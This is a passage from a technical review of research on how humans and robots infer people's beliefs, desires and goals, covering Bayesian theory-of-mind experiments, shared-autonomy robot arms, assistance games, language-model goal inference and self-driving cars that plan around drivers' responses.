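Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The animations varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. The researchers analysed 73 of the 78 animations, leaving out five in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent.

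In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online had to infer the locations of three food carts they couldn't see. They knew that the student preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one case he looked at the north spot, went to the west spot, and then came back to eat at the north one. Most people concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. This arrangement explains his path if A was closed, since he would otherwise have stayed in the west.

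The researchers compared their full model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the student already knows where everything is, and the second assumes that walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from features of his movement, such as whether he moved towards a truck, using weights fitted to participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgment on cases the researchers had not used to fit the model.

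| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the person has full knowledge was bound to fail at predicting judgments about beliefs. But it also did worse at predicting judgments about desires, just as the robot misjudged what the person wanted because it assumed they knew where the mug was. Designers therefore have a reason to model beliefs even if they care only about goals.

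The movement features predicted belief judgments about as well as the full model. However, their predictions fell mostly into two clusters, so they captured the broad difference between cases but few of the finer ones. They also needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

The correlation of 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the 73 animations were variations on seven basic situations and people's ratings of desires hardly changed within each one. After controlling for the situation, the researchers found almost no correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings for desires (0.07), and a correlation of 0.28 for beliefs. The model clearly captures what people infer from each kind of situation, but the evidence that it captures differences between animations of the same situation is weak.

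As in the 2009 maze experiments, the test compared the model's inferences with human judgments rather than with a real person's beliefs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are more rational than those others really are. They consider this less of a problem for walking to lunch than for the choices studied in behavioural economics, because people may well plan short walks efficiently.

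As the hidden carts suggest, a robot can also use these methods to learn about places it cannot see by watching a person who can. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple way to do this. The observer applies the usual Bayesian update to every combination of a goal and an initial state of the world. The method assumes that the person knows the world perfectly and only the observer is uncertain. This avoids solving a POMDP for every combination, but the observer can't recognise when the person is mistaken.

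### People who misjudge their own future choices

People can also be wrong about what they will do later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines false beliefs about the world with hyperbolic discounting, a psychological model of temptation. This model divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience.

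With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

Temptation affects behaviour differently depending on whether the person expects it. Evans and colleagues describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is naive, meaning that she did not expect to be tempted. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes that people are consistent would have trouble explaining either route, because Alice walked past the turning to a nearer branch of the same doughnut shop and Beth's detour would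 seem unnecessary.

The researchers' algorithm calculates how likely each of many possible agents would be to take the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule. The agents differ in their preferences, beliefs about which places are open, impatience, level of random error, and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated, like Beth). From Alice's path, the algorithm infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she wouldn't have given in.

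If Beth's path passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. When the researchers asked 71 people to explain one of the two paths without any background, false beliefs and simple preferences were more common explanations than temptation. A separate group of 120 people, who knew that the person had accurate information and had already seen them go to the café, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Like the algorithm, people used what they knew about a person's knowledge to explain an apparent mistake.

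The final experiment showed someone choosing the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the visit to the café. The algorithm gave a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a version without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54 percent (±7 points) judged that the person preferred the café. An even split is within that margin, so the result is weak evidence that people tend to make the same inference as the algorithm. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to use more realistic settings and to find a better standard than human judgment.

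### Wrong ideas about how a machine responds

A person can know exactly where everything is and still misunderstand what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who operate a machine with unfamiliar controls. The machine follows a transition function T, but the person acts as though it followed a different one, T̂. Their Q-values come from T̂, so actions that are almost ideal under T̂ may work poorly on the real machine.

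The method starts with tasks whose goals the researchers know. It searches for the T̂ that makes the person's actions most probable under noisy rationality, then uses that T̂ to interpret the person's actions when their goal is unknown.

Many versions of T̂ can explain the same actions. If the person has attempted only one task, the algorithm could infer that they expect every button to take them straight to the target, which would make any behaviour look sensible. Reddy and colleagues used two remedies. One was to observe people on several tasks with different targets, because a single T̂ then has to explain their actions on all of them. The other was to restrict T̂ to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had mixed up the buttons.

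Once the robot has T̂, it can help without knowing the person's final goal. When the person presses a button, the robot uses T̂ to work out where they expected the machine to go next. It then takes the action whose actual result is closest to that.

The researchers first tested this on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. One user tried to steer an object to a target as though inertia did not exist, so the object swung around the target or left the screen. The algorithm correctly recovered this belief. Another user had the controls scrambled. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from this user's actions, but inferred accurate ones when given the learned T̂. Estimating the rewards and T̂ together did better than chance, but much worse than first learning T̂ from known goals.

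Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. Without assistance, people played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game.

Assistance led to significantly more successful landings and fewer crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Players also switched between thrusters more quickly, from 18 to 84 actions a minute, which helped them keep the spacecraft stable.

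The assistance clearly helped, but the algorithm may not have found what people believed. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, which may explain some of the improvement, and the study didn't test a version of the game that was simply slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might understand a system but plan with a simplified version of it because the full one is too demanding. This matters little if a robot is correcting people's actions, but it would matter if the robot were deciding whether to explain the controls, since an explanation can't help someone who already understands them.

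The method assumes that T̂ stays the same, which is more plausible for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward than for a beginner. In the tests with continuous motion, T̂ had at most seven adjustable parameters. Reddy and colleagues expected that estimating more of them would require better ways to rule out false explanations.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time

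Knowing a person's goals in advance makes it easier to learn their beliefs, but a robot often knows neither. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) estimate both together. They developed the method for neuroscience experiments on animals and describe the animals as "rational but not optimal". In their model, an animal chooses the best action according to its own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

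Their test task takes place in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes briefly somewhere on the ground, and the animal gets a reward if it stops close enough to where the light was. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to judge its position from the apparent motion of the ground. If it misses, it may have misjudged its speed or not cared enough to get closer.

A list of parameters, θ, describes what the animal wants, how it thinks its movements work and how noisy its senses are. The method has three steps:

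1. Train a neural network on many simulated versions of the task, with θ as one of its inputs. The network then gives a good action for any θ, so the researchers don't have to solve a new POMDP each time they consider another value.
2. For the current guess at θ, simulate many sequences of what the animal might have seen, along with the beliefs it would have formed. This is necessary because the observer can see where the animal was but not what its noisy senses told it.
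3. Adjust θ to make the observed actions and the simulated observations more probable, then repeat from step 2.

With simulated animals, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. This test favours the method, because the simulated animals were built from the same model used to interpret their behaviour. Kwon and colleagues had not yet applied the method to real behaviour.

Their success also depends on describing the possible rewards and beliefs with fairly few parameters. If any reward could be paired with any false belief, too many combinations would fit the same actions to tell them apart.

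### Using language models to infer mental states

All these methods need someone to list the possible beliefs and write a simulation of the task. This is manageable for food trucks, but a home contains far more objects and places to look. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to do part of this work.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, created a test with 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home. Its 600 questions, half about beliefs and half about goals, each have two possible answers. Examples include:

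- Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that has no cupcake in it. If she wants a cupcake, she probably thinks there is one inside.
- Charles has walked past the fridge and kept searching elsewhere. If he wants salmon, he probably thinks there isn't any in the fridge.
- Mary opens a cabinet that contains crisps, then closes it. She is probably looking for something else.

BIP-ALM turns the video and a written description into a list of objects, places and actions. It then treats the two possible answers to a question as competing hypotheses about the person's mind. A language model, fine-tuned on examples of household activity, estimates how probable the person's actions would be under each hypothesis. The language model replaces the planner that would otherwise calculate Q-values, but BIP-ALM still compares the hypotheses using Bayesian inference.

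Jin and colleagues found that BIP-ALM significantly outperformed the existing models they tested, including GPT-4, which made large and systematic errors. People answered the questions well. The comparison supports combining language models with inverse planning, but because it dates from January 2024, it provides little evidence about how well current language models would do by themselves.

The test is also easier than the problem a robot faces. A typical question gives the person's goal and asks about their belief, or the other way round, whereas a robot watching someone walk to a cupboard may have neither. Each question offers only two answers, so the system doesn't have to generate the right hypothesis. A correct answer counts the same whether the system gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, but that difference would matter to a robot deciding whether to fetch the mug. The people are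 simulated, so good results may not carry over to real behaviour.

*AutoToM* (2025) builds its hypotheses and model for each question, so users don't have to specify them in advance. The system proposes possible values for the hidden mental states, chooses which of those states to include and decides which moments are relevant. It then runs Bayesian inverse planning and uses the result to adjust the model. For example, explaining why someone opened the wrong cupboard requires a model of their beliefs, but working out which of two cups in plain view they are reaching for may not.

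This flexibility doesn't guarantee better answers. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) compares AutoToM with a language model used without inverse planning and with the paper's own method. That method learns about beliefs from behaviour without being given the correct beliefs. The table shows scores out of 1 on text questions involving two beliefs, using two language models.

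| Method | Beliefs, Qwen2.5-72B | Actions, Qwen2.5-72B | Beliefs, Qwen3-32B | Actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief graphs | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.885 |
| AutoToM | 0.985 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.850 |
| Language model alone | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.810 | 0.910 |

AutoToM had the highest score for beliefs with Qwen2.5-72B and the lowest with Qwen3-32B, so its performance depends heavily on the language model. The language model alone was often close to the more elaborate methods, and with Qwen3-32B it had the best score for actions. Because these questions cover only one step and a few mutually exclusive beliefs, they give little indication of how well a method would follow someone's beliefs through a long search.

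*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same approach to robotics. A language model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the person did. But *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) notes that recent systems in which language models track one another's beliefs and goals have been limited to games or synthetic settings.

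A correct estimate of someone's beliefs is useful only if the system can act on it. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests whether language models can do so in household tasks and appointment scheduling. It separately checks whether a model understands the state of the world, what each person had access to, what they believe, what they would decide and what happens when they carry out the decision. A person who missed a message might make a reasonable plan that is bound to fail, and a good assistant would have to recognise both facts. In some results, models inferred beliefs well but did not plan optimally, a weakness that a test with only belief questions would miss.

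## Assisting a person whose goal is uncertain

A robot usually has to start helping before it knows which of several plausible goals a person has, and an action that helps with one goal can interfere with another.

Fern and colleagues modelled this choice in 2007 as an assistant POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named this kind of model a hidden-goal MDP. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. Both earn the same rewards, so the assistant has no aims of its own. The designer supplies the list of goals, how common each one is, and the person's policy. The policy doesn't have to be good, so it can include a real person's bad habits.

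An assistant rarely has an accurate model of a new user's policy. In the 2014 version by Fern and colleagues, the assistant initially assumes that the user is close to rational and corrects this assumption as it observes more of the user's behaviour, so it is useful early on. They tested it in two computer games and in a tool that predicts which folder a user is looking for and offers shortcuts to it. The assistants substantially reduced people's effort in all three. The folder assistant also compared favourably with one that other researchers had designed for that task. Fern and colleagues accept that simpler engineering would have been enough for these tasks, but they wanted one method that designers could apply to many.

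### Help that a person can refuse

Because the general problem is hard to solve, Fern and colleagues also studied an easier version, the helper-action MDP. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers to help with one action. The person takes that action if it suits their goal, earning a bonus of 1, and otherwise carries on as they would have without the offer. The model assumes that people manage reasonably well on their own, always accept useful help, and lose nothing when an offer is useless.

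Under these conditions, the assistant can do well without planning ahead, by making the offer most likely to suit the person given the goals that are still possible. Fern and colleagues proved that the expected number of bonuses it misses, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the starting distribution over goals. With eight equally likely folders, it misses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bonuses on average, however long the task.

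The limit is this low because every refusal rules out goals. If the assistant offers help with opening one folder and the user opens another, the user's goal can't be one that the offer would have suited. The remaining goals together had at most half of the probability before the refusal, since otherwise the assistant would have offered help with the other folder. Eight equally likely goals therefore become at most four after one refusal, two after the second and one after the third.

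### Planning as if the goal were about to become known

A robot arm can't use this method directly, because it moves continuously and a wrong movement has a cost. A common shortcut is QMDP, which researchers also call hindsight optimisation. For each possible goal g, the robot works out Q_g(x, u_R), the Q-value that its action u_R would have in situation x if g were known to be the goal. It then chooses the action with the highest average:

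u_R = the action that maximises Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u_R)

Here b(g) is the robot's estimate of the probability that the person's goal is g. The robot only has to solve one ordinary MDP per goal, which is far easier than solving a POMDP.

A robot that averages over the user's possible goals, rather than guessing the most likely one and helping with that, can sometimes help before it knows what the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of a robot hand in front of two objects, either of which the user might want. If the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the robot gives no assistance. If it is further back, moving forward helps with both, so the robot can start moving with no idea which object the user wants.

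The shortcut fails when the robot must give up some immediate reward to learn the person's goal. Each Q_g is the value of an action if the robot acts perfectly for goal g from the next step onwards. Averaging these values therefore amounts to assuming that the goal will become known after one step, whatever the robot does now.

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and reaching the right one is worth 10. Committing to one of them is worth 5 on average, and a compromise is worth 7. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals nothing, while asking lowers it by 2 and reveals the goal.

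| Action | Score under the shortcut | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to one goal | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7 at most |
| Ask | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 |

The shortcut gives waiting the highest score because it assumes that the robot will know the goal afterwards. But waiting gives the robot no new information. The best it can do next is ask, which is worth 8, so waiting first is worth 7. Since its estimate hasn't changed, the robot repeats the same calculation at each step and waits forever, losing 1 each time.

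Javdani and colleagues reply that information keeps arriving in shared control, where a person and a robot operate the same arm. The person moves a joystick the whole time, and each movement is evidence about their goal. If each wait in the example instead reveals the goal with probability p, the robot needs 1/p waits on average, so waiting until the goal is clear is worth 10 − 1/p. This is 8.75 when p = 0.8, which makes waiting better than asking, but only 6 when p = 0.25. The shortcut chooses correctly here as long as each wait is more likely than not to reveal the goal.

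They also argue that a robot arm shouldn't try too hard to gather information. To learn the most, it would have to move to wherever the possible goals call for the most different joystick movements, which could mean working against the user. Earlier research also suggested that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. These are good reasons for an arm that someone is steering, but they don't apply to some other robots, such as a car edging towards the next lane.

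The argument depends on the user's continued input, but the planner in these experiments assumed that the user would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish the task alone. This assumption saved computation and made the planner less sensitive to errors in the model of the user. The robot still learned from each joystick movement, but its plans did not account for what it would learn from the next one.

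### Sharing control of a robot arm

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in 2013. Policy blending predicts a single goal, computes how the robot would reach it alone, and mixes that movement with the user's command. The robot's movement gets more weight as confidence in the prediction rises. In these experiments, confidence depended on how close the hand was to the nearest target, so the robot gave no help until the hand was fairly close to a target.

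Both methods used noisy rationality to estimate the goal from the user's joystick input. They ignored the path of the arm because the robot partly controlled it. If the robot had moved the arm towards a cup and then treated that movement as evidence, it would have assigned a higher probability to the cup being the goal without any new information from the user.

The robot's cost for each moment was constant while the hand was far from a target, then fell steadily as the hand got close. With hindsight optimisation, this made the arm move towards all the likely targets at first and give less help near the end, so the user could adjust the final grip. The calculation was simple enough to repeat 50 times a second.

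In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The advantage was largest on the trials that took longest with blending.

Even so, the participants didn't prefer hindsight optimisation. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant who had become faster with hindsight optimisation still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

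The recordings suggest one reason for the disagreement. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and only corrected its direction. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, even when knowing their goal would not have changed how it moved. Their problem was with how the robot reached for objects, which a better estimate of the goal could not fix.

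*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni et al., 2017) added a harder task, in which participants used a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm can move in six ways, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so users have to keep switching between three modes. Eating independently is one of the most important uses for such arms, but people who own one generally don't attempt it because it takes too much effort.

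Twenty-three people took part, and the researchers analysed results from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite itself. The table compares hindsight optimisation with the other three.

| Measure | Against direct control | Against blending | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
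| Success rate | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.0498) | No significant difference |
| Time | Faster (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) | Slower (p = 0.001) |
| Joystick input | Less (p < 0.001) | Less (p < 0.001) | More (p < 0.001) |
| Feeling of control | Lower (p = 0.008) | Lower (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Preference ranking | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.006) | No significant difference |

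Hindsight optimisation had a clear advantage in time and effort, and eight people never had to switch modes with it. The evidence for a higher success rate than blending is much weaker, because the p-value is just below 0.05.

Blending was no faster than direct control. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level required to help, and it provided help only 31 percent of the time. The hardest part came at the beginning, when the user had to turn the fork to point downwards. Every bite required this turn, so hindsight optimisation could help with it while it was still unclear which bite the user wanted. By the time blending started to help, users had done most of the difficult work.

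This time, people preferred hindsight optimisation to blending, although they felt less in control. Perhaps people care less about control and more about help when a task is difficult. The two studies also differed in their robots, joysticks and participants, so task difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The participants in the feeding study were able-bodied, and people who depend on an assistive arm every day could have different priorities.

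The feeding study also revealed a problem that better goal inference wouldn't solve. The camera's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly off, and when users tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back. The robot had the right goal but treated the estimate as certain, so it couldn't use the users' corrections as evidence that the estimate was wrong. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect this kind of disagreement and give less help.

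In a third study, a person tied a ribbon around each of four gift boxes and a robot stamped each one, but they couldn't work on the same box at once. With hindsight optimisation, the robot moved towards boxes that the person was unlikely to choose next and changed course if the person did. Under the alternative method, the robot waited until one prediction reached 50 percent, then chose a box and stuck with it. With hindsight optimisation, people spent less time idle and less time within 8 centimetres of the robot's hand. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has committed to a box can use a faster, more carefully optimised movement.

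### When the person knows the robot is learning

Javdani and colleagues assumed that users act as though the robot weren't helping, but some users broke this assumption by letting the robot do most of the work. In 2015, they hoped to replace the assumption by modelling the interaction as a game between the person and the robot.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed a game of this kind, now usually called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person and the robot have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The person also knows that the robot is trying to learn it, so they may choose an action partly to teach the robot.

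In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values staples slightly more. If they consider only their own output, they will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot will conclude that they prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

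When both players choose as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At these limits, 92 of the preferred item are worth as much as 51 of each. The robot can therefore learn more by allowing that the person may be teaching it. If it assumed that the person was considering only their own output, it would infer from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5. It would still make the right choice here, but it would be far too certain about θ if it needed the value for another decision.

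Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know the person's preferences. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible preference. With three actions and ten possible preferences, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at each step, so this approach is practical only for very small problems.

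Another difficulty is that the best pair of policies is only best if both players follow it. In the paperclip game, the person has to work out that making one of each will be a useful signal. Real people may not do this, or may use a different signal from the one the robot expects.

For years, researchers could apply assistance games only to simple examples. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies one to Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build something without being shown the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant can't use hindsight optimisation, which would require calculating a separate Q-value for each one.

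AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. Its neural network predicts what the person will do and which actions will earn rewards. AssistanceZero searches ahead using both predictions, so it can plan while still uncertain about the person's goal. It performed better than reinforcement learning without this kind of planning and than imitating people. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

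To make the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of how people build, which turns the game back into a POMDP. The assistant can still learn a great deal from a player's actions, but training doesn't optimize the player's policy for teaching the assistant. The results are therefore good evidence for planning under uncertainty with a huge number of goals, but weaker evidence about teaching.

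### Goals proposed by language models

AssistanceZero allows for an enormous range of possible goals, but they are all arrangements of blocks. A cook might want something the designer never considered. Some recent robots use language models to propose possible goals as they work.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, which infers a person's goal from what they say and do. If someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, a language model might suggest fruit oatmeal and a parfait as possible goals. The model scores how well each goal fits the person's words and actions, and drops goals that no longer fit. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely goals.

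Unlike a robot that uses hindsight optimisation, BALI can decide to ask a question. It does so when:

H(g) > C × log n

Here H(g) is the entropy of the robot's estimate, n is the number of plausible goals and C is the penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Because log n is the highest entropy possible for n goals, the rule compares C with the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. For four goals with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that share is 0.68, so the robot would ask as soon as C fell below 0.68.

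To choose a question, the robot estimates how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. Asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled would distinguish oatmeal from a parfait. For simplicity, the calculation treats every answer as equally likely, even when the robot already has a good idea of what the person will say.

The rule for when to ask depends on how uncertain the robot is, but not on whether the uncertainty matters. If the person might be making any of four pasta dishes and all of them need boiling water next, the robot can start boiling water and ask later. In the earlier example with two goals, the robot was right to ask because asking was worth 8 and the compromise only 7. If the compromise had been worth 9, asking would have been a mistake, even though the robot would have been just as uncertain.

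Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking tasks based on 30 recipes, which the robot did not know in advance. The recipes averaged about 23 steps. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the robot added and how often its top guess about the goal was correct. GOOD is an earlier method that infers goals from conversation alone.

| Method | Extra steps | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 3.1 | 79% |
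| BALI with questions, smaller language model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Larger language model alone | 11.4 | 45% |
| Smaller language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% |

When it asked no questions, BALI was hardly better than GOOD or the smaller language model at identifying the goal, but it added far fewer unnecessary steps. Its way of choosing actions seems to have helped even when its top guess was wrong, perhaps because an action can suit several recipes. Asking questions improved its guesses considerably, and it needed only about two per task. However, the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with Ghose and colleagues' report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 6 to 7 percent of the task, which would normally imply an accuracy above 90 percent.

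Open-ended goals still made the task harder. A version of BALI that was given the 30 recipes and many ways of making each one added only 0.12 unnecessary steps per task when it asked no questions and none when it did. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The real robot was tested only in three demonstrations with members of the research group, and each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. That may be acceptable when people take turns in a kitchen, but it would be too slow for an arm that has to respond to a joystick.

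A language model can also provide the action model, as it does in BIP-ALM. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a different picture of how the structure should look from their side. The robot considers four pictures the person might have and initially gives each a probability of 0.25. The language model judges how well the person's moves fit each picture, so the robot doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each one. A conventional program checks that every move the robot proposes is physically possible.

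In a pilot study, five people needed 5.2 steps on average with this robot and 6.4 with one that used the same language model but didn't estimate their goal. Estimating the goal may have helped, but the sample is tiny, and the robot updated its estimate only about twice in each task.

The study also included a robot trained by reinforcement learning with another artificial agent as its partner. In simulation, two such agents finished the structure in all ten attempts, in an average of five steps. With people, the robot finished once in five attempts, and the other four participants gave up in frustration. Two agents that learn together can probably develop ways of coordinating that a person doesn't know. Assistance games face the same difficulty.

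In the construction task, the language model's judgments take the place of likelihoods in a Bayesian calculation. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) describes a robot that does not use such a calculation. The robot is a rubbish bin on wheels that moves around a university café and has to decide whether people want to use it. When someone glances at the robot or it comes within 1.2 metres of them, a vision-language model examines a short video clip. The robot then approaches, leaves, or keeps moving gradually towards them to see how they react.

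This looks like a POMDP, but Bu and colleagues explain why their system is not one:

- The model estimates the probability of an intention given the video. To update an estimate in a POMDP, the robot would need the probability of the video given each intention.
- The system judges each clip separately, so it doesn't carry an estimate from one clip to the next.
- It measures uncertainty by how much five answers from the model disagree, and this measure is not a calibrated probability.
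- The model chooses an action in response to a prompt, without calculating which action has the highest expected reward.

The first difference determines whether the robot can combine evidence. Suppose the model processes two independent clips of the same person and outputs a probability of 0.8 for each that the person wants to interact. If the model started from a prior of 0.5, each clip is fairly strong evidence, and together they should raise the probability to 0.94. If the prior was 0.8, on the assumption that most people like robots, neither clip added any evidence and the probability should stay at 0.8. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the robot can't determine from it which calculation is right.

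Bu and colleagues tested the system on recordings from days they hadn't used to train it. In 108 clips where it detected a glance, it chose the correct action 73 or 74 percent of the time, depending on how it combined the five answers. The descriptions of what people were doing were correct only 60 percent of the time. A single expert, who had also helped label the original data, judged the results. Because these were recordings, nobody could react to the robot's choices.

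The results also show why calibration matters. When the model's answers disagreed too much, the robot continued its gradual approach by default. The expert judged this appropriate in only 10 of 22 cases with one method of combining the answers, and in 5 of 11 with the other. In more than half of these cases, the person had already made their intention clear enough for the robot to act on it.

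## Probing a driver: the 2016 studies by Sadigh and colleagues

When the rubbish bin in the café is unsure about someone, it moves gradually towards them to see how they react, a behaviour its designers chose in advance. Two papers from 2016 describe how a self-driving car can instead calculate which movement would draw a useful reaction from another driver. One gives the car a model of how the driver will respond to it, and the other uses this model to find out whether the driver is paying attention.

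### Planning through the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that a car's actions affect what other drivers do. For example, a driver will often slow down for a car that starts to merge. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles can't take this effect into account when it plans.

The group avoided modelling the two drivers as players in a game, each choosing a plan with the other's plan in mind. Sadigh (2017) explains why in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that covers both studies in more detail. Solving such games takes too much computation even with a small set of possible states and actions, and nobody had a method for continuous steering and acceleration. People also don't seem to solve games in everyday tasks.

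Even a complete solution might not predict the other driver. As Dragan notes, a game between people with different aims can have many equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither player would gain by changing only their own plan. At a four-way stop, "I go and you wait" is one equilibrium and "you go and I wait" is another. Solving the game wouldn't reveal which one the other driver has in mind.

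The researchers made a simpler assumption. The driver knows what the robot will do over the next few moments, takes this plan as fixed, and responds in whatever way earns them the most reward. The robot then chooses its own plan with that response in mind:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

Here u_R and u_H are the robot's and the driver's sequences of actions over the next N time steps, R_R and R_H are their total rewards over those steps, and x₀ is the current situation. The driver's optimisation is nested inside the robot's. To score a possible plan, the robot first finds the actions that would maximise the driver's reward given that plan, then calculates its own total reward from both sequences.

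*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes this as a leader–follower game. The robot is always the leader, so the model cannot represent a driver who speeds up to warn the robot off. Sadigh accepts that the model would work badly in adversarial situations but expects it to be good enough for most everyday driving.

The driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, w · f(x, u_R, u_H). The features cover:

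- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- how far the car's speed is from the limit
- whether the car is pointing along the road
- how close it is to the robot car, with a penalty that extends further along the robot's direction of travel

The researchers learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from one person's driving in a simulator. The autonomous cars around that person followed preset routes and never reacted. This matches the model's assumption that the person responds to fixed plans, but the data provide no evidence about how people drive when they can influence the other car.

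### How the response changes with the plan

The robot improves its plan through small adjustments, so it needs to know how each adjustment would change its reward. Part of the effect is direct, and part comes through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

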